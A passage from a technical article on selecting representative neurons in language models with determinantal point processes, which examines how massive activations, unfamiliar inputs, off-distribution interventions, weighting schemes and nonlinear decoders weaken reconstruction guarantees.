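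The difficulty remains when SAE latents replace neurons if the SAE is trained to minimise squared error. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average update to an isolated feature's output direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so the SAE learns rare features slowly.

### Very large activations

Some activations have the opposite problem and contribute far too much to the sum of squares. In the middle layers of the ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the first principal component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of the residual stream. Let w₁ be this share. If a method reconstructs the first component almost exactly and leaves a fraction u of the total variance unexplained, the unexplained fraction of everything else is about

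u / (1 − w₁).

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The bound for the DPP can be misleading in the same way. Suppose that PCA with 64 components did as well as those SAEs, which is generous to the bound because the SAEs did better than PCA. The factor k + 1 is 65, so the bound allows the selected neurons to leave 2.4% of the total variance unexplained. Everything outside the first component makes up only about 0.11% of the total, so a bound that looks excellent allows an error 21 times as large as all of this variance.

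A large first component has a milder effect on the selection itself because, whatever its size, it takes up only one of the k directions and adds a total of exactly 1 to the leverage scores. This contribution is shared among a few coordinates if the component is spread over them, but if it lies almost along a single coordinate, that coordinate has a score close to 1. With k = 50, the other 49 directions still describe the remaining variance, whereas the large component determines the whole selection when k = 1.

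Hidden neurons can be affected too. The large values first appear when an MLP block writes them into the residual stream. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the block's output is then approximately a mixture of a few columns of its last matrix, so only a few hidden neurons produce it. These neurons would probably have leverage scores well above the average but may provide little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the large activations in Qwen3-4B point in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

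Mao and colleagues also found a real counterpart to the gate example, in which a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the large activations appear. The coordinate's position is fixed for a given model. Dropping this coordinate and holding it at its mean could switch off the large activations on every token, even if its variance is very small.

The problem depends on the model and the layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in models such as OLMo-1124-7B. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance there, while the other models require hundreds. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component explains over 90% of the variance in the middle of the network but 11% in the last layer.

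Leaving out the first token of each text is enough for some models. It reduces the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. One can also drop every token whose activations are unusually large. In tests on a set of public SAEs for Qwen models, removing about 0.8% of tokens almost eliminated the gap between the two unexplained fractions. Dropping tokens suits a DPP well because each column of X still contains the activations of one original neuron. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead subtracts the first component before training an SAE and adds it back afterwards. Subtracting it from X before running the DPP would turn each column into a mixture of neurons.

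### Inputs unlike the sample

Neurons selected on one set of inputs may reconstruct activations on other inputs badly. Suppose two neurons have equal activations on every input in the sample, and a DPP with k = 1 keeps one of them. On a new input, the first neuron has activation 1 and the second has 0. The reconstruction gives both neurons the activation of the one that was kept, so the squared error is 1 whichever neuron the DPP kept.

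Part of the guarantee survives such a change. Since the factor k + 1 that Cortinovis and Kressner proved holds for any orthonormal V, one can keep the V from the old sample and apply the theorem to the matrix X_new of new activations. If the reconstruction uses the coefficients from the proof, which depend only on V and the chosen set, its average squared error is at most

(k + 1)‖X_new − X_new VVᵀ‖².

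In the two-neuron example, the old direction leaves an error of 1/2, and the bound of 2 × 1/2 equals the actual error. The right-hand side requires no labels, so a researcher can check it on any new text. Coefficients fitted to the old sample by least squares have a smaller error on that sample but do not have this guarantee on new inputs.

Reconstruction error can increase considerably on new inputs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained on a single domain, and the specialised ones explain about 15% to 20% more of the variance. If a general-purpose selection of neurons has a similar disadvantage on specialised text, a researcher would have to draw a new selection for each domain. Even a small reconstruction error on new inputs does not limit the output error, because these inputs may lie close to a gate that the old ones never approached.

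### Activations that the network never produces

To test a selection, a researcher usually keeps the chosen neurons at their true values and replaces the others with their means or with linear predictions. Each value may be normal by itself even though the network never produces that combination. A linear prediction can also be negative for a ReLU neuron, whose real activations are always zero or positive.

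Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual coordinates between inputs can produce activations outside the natural set unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, they include the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre.

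The example with h₁ = z and h₂ = z² − 1 shows the danger. All natural activations lie on a parabola. Suppose that a later neuron computes

ReLU(2h₁ − h₂ − 2).

On the parabola, the expression in brackets equals −(z − 1)², which is never positive, so this neuron never fires. Keeping h₁ and replacing h₂ with its mean of 0 changes the expression to 2z − 2, and the neuron then fires on the 16% of inputs with z above 1. An experiment could therefore attribute to h₁ an effect it never has in the unmodified network.

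Grant and colleagues construct a similar circuit in which an intervention produces the expected answer through a neuron that no natural input activates. They also show that changes in the activations can be harmless, for instance when the next weight matrix maps the change to zero. In measurements on language models, SAE reconstructions and two other common interventions shifted the distribution of activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this shift alone does not invalidate the experiments' conclusions. As one precaution, they suggest checking whether the intervention activates ReLU neurons that are normally silent.

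This check is still needed when the reconstruction error is small. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to altered activations. Liu and Chen then tried to identify which of the interventions that gave the intended answer had depended on a planted pathway. On a gendered-pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the interventions that depended on a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that did not.

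It is less clear how often this happens in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement, where the search for an intervention had to avoid the directions the model normally uses. The check examines neurons one at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations of normal values. None of these interventions reconstructed a layer from a few neurons, and the rate for DPP selections is unknown.

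### Weighting neurons by their effect on the output

The simplest remedy multiplies each neuron's column by a weight dⱼ that reflects its effect on the output. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these weights. Multiplying a column by a positive number does not change the span of any set of columns, so a given selection reconstructs the layer exactly as before. Only the measure of its error changes, to

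Σ dⱼ²‖xⱼ − CC⁺xⱼ‖²,

where xⱼ is the column of neuron j. If the DPP uses the first k right singular vectors of XD, the average of this weighted error is at most k + 1 times PCA's error on XD.

Weighting the rows works in the same way. In GPT-2 Small, multiplying the squared errors on the 2.3% of tokens without any consensus by 43 would give those tokens the same total weight as all the others. Liu and Han also weight the rows when they scale each one to length one. In each case, the guarantee covers the weighted error, and the error on ordinary tokens may rise.

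The weights are difficult to choose. Suppose the layer in the gate example has a third neuron with variance 1 and no effect on the output. Without weights, a DPP with k = 2 picks h₁ and this third neuron. Gradient-based weights do not help, because the gradient with respect to h₂ is 0 except exactly at the gate's threshold. Weights based on ablation work better. Replacing either h₁ or h₂ by its mean causes a mean squared change of 50 in the output, while replacing the third neuron changes nothing. If each column is weighted so that its mean square equals this change, the DPP picks h₁ and h₂.

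Ablating 4,096 neurons separately takes 4,096 runs of the later layers on every batch, while the gradient-based scores that Arora and colleagues use for circuits need only one backward pass. Ablating one neuron at a time also underestimates the importance of neurons that can replace one another, such as the six that make a model write "an" before a vowel.

Large ablation effects can be misleading too, at least for SAE latents. In five of the models with very large activations, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by how much ablating each one harms the model's predictions. On average, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another random seed. Several latents jointly reconstruct the first component while their other contributions cancel, so removing one leaves some of those contributions uncancelled. After excluding latents partly aligned with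 the first component, 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 had a match. A model's own neurons do not change between runs, but their contributions may also cancel.

Separate weights ignore such interactions between neurons. Suppose that 100 dropped neurons each shift the output by 0.01 in the same direction. The squared effects add up to 0.01, but the total shift is 1, and its square is 100 times larger. To account for this, one needs a full sensitivity matrix G, with one row per neuron and one column per output. If the later layers are approximately linear with matrix G, the output error is

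‖XG − X_S B‖²,

where X_S holds the chosen columns and B the best coefficients. The task is now to approximate one matrix, XG, with columns of another, X.

The factor k + 1 does not carry over to this task, and no other finite factor can replace it. Suppose the 4,096 columns of X are perpendicular and have length one, and the output is their sum. Then XG is a single column, which PCA reproduces with no error. Any choice of 50 neurons misses the other 4,046 terms of the sum and leaves 98.8% of the squared output unexplained. The weaker bound for a linear readout still holds. It is ‖G‖₂²E(S), where ‖G‖₂ is the largest singular value of G, and it allows for the error to lie in the direction that G amplifies most.

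The square example shows that even correct weights can fail to improve the selection. If the output is h₁ + h₂, both neurons have a gradient of 1, so gradient-based weights change nothing and the DPP still picks h₂. Replacing h₁ with its mean then gives the output a mean squared error of 1, while keeping h₁ and computing h₂ from it would give no error.

### Nonlinear kernels and decoders

A nonlinear kernel changes which neurons count as similar, but it does not necessarily detect that one determines another. In the square example, the mean squared difference between h₁ and h₂ is 3. The Gaussian kernel that Mariet and Sra use in DIVNET therefore gives the two neurons a similarity of e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, and treats them as unrelated. The bound on the error in the original activations also no longer applies with such a kernel.

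Mapping entropy, the measure that Mele and colleagues use, does not rely on linear reconstruction, but it selects h₂ here, as the DPP does. It uses only the signs of the activations, and h₂ is positive when z is above 1 or below −1. Keeping h₂ gives a mapping entropy of 0, because the patterns that become indistinguishable have equal frequencies. Keeping h₁ gives 0.07, because the frequencies are then 0.16 and 0.34. Mapping entropy is therefore lower for h₂, even though the value of h₁ determines both signs.

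In this example, a nonlinear decoder can learn the rule h₂ = h₁² − 1 and reconstruct the layer from h₁ alone. A limited version of such a decoder adds the squares and pairwise products of the chosen neurons to a linear regression, which means 1,275 extra terms for k = 50. But the theorems compare subsets by their linear error, so they do not show which neurons a nonlinear decoder should receive.

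If the decoder is unrestricted, the choice of neurons is meaningless. When a single neuron has a different activation on every input in the sample, a lookup table can reconstruct the entire matrix X exactly from that neuron, whatever the neuron responds to. Testing on new inputs exposes a lookup table, but a decoder that works on new inputs may still perform computations that the network never does. Liu and Chen cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm. A low reconstruction error is therefore weaker evidence about the role of the selected neurons when the decoder is powerful.

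### Training on the output error

The most direct remedy is to optimise for preserving the model's output. An end-to-end SAE does this by minimising the change in output when its reconstruction replaces the real activations. In the gate example, this training would heavily penalise losing the sign of h₂, however small the variance of h₂. One could choose neurons the same way, by searching for the k neurons that best preserve the output when the others are fixed at their means.

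Both approaches lose the error guarantee with factor k + 1. They also require running the later layers during the search, whereas a DPP needs only XᵀX. A selection that preserves the output on one task may also drop everything the network uses for other tasks.

A search that optimises the output can also find the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen tested distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in a layer such that swapping activations along it between two prompts changes the answer as intended. They trained it on models with planted pathways that pushed some later neurons outside their normal range. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes got more than half of their effect from those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activations in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not remove the false successes that occurred when the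 search had to avoid the directions the model uses. An end-to-end SAE or neuron search may need a similar penalty, and the selected neurons would still have to pass ablation tests that were not used to choose them.
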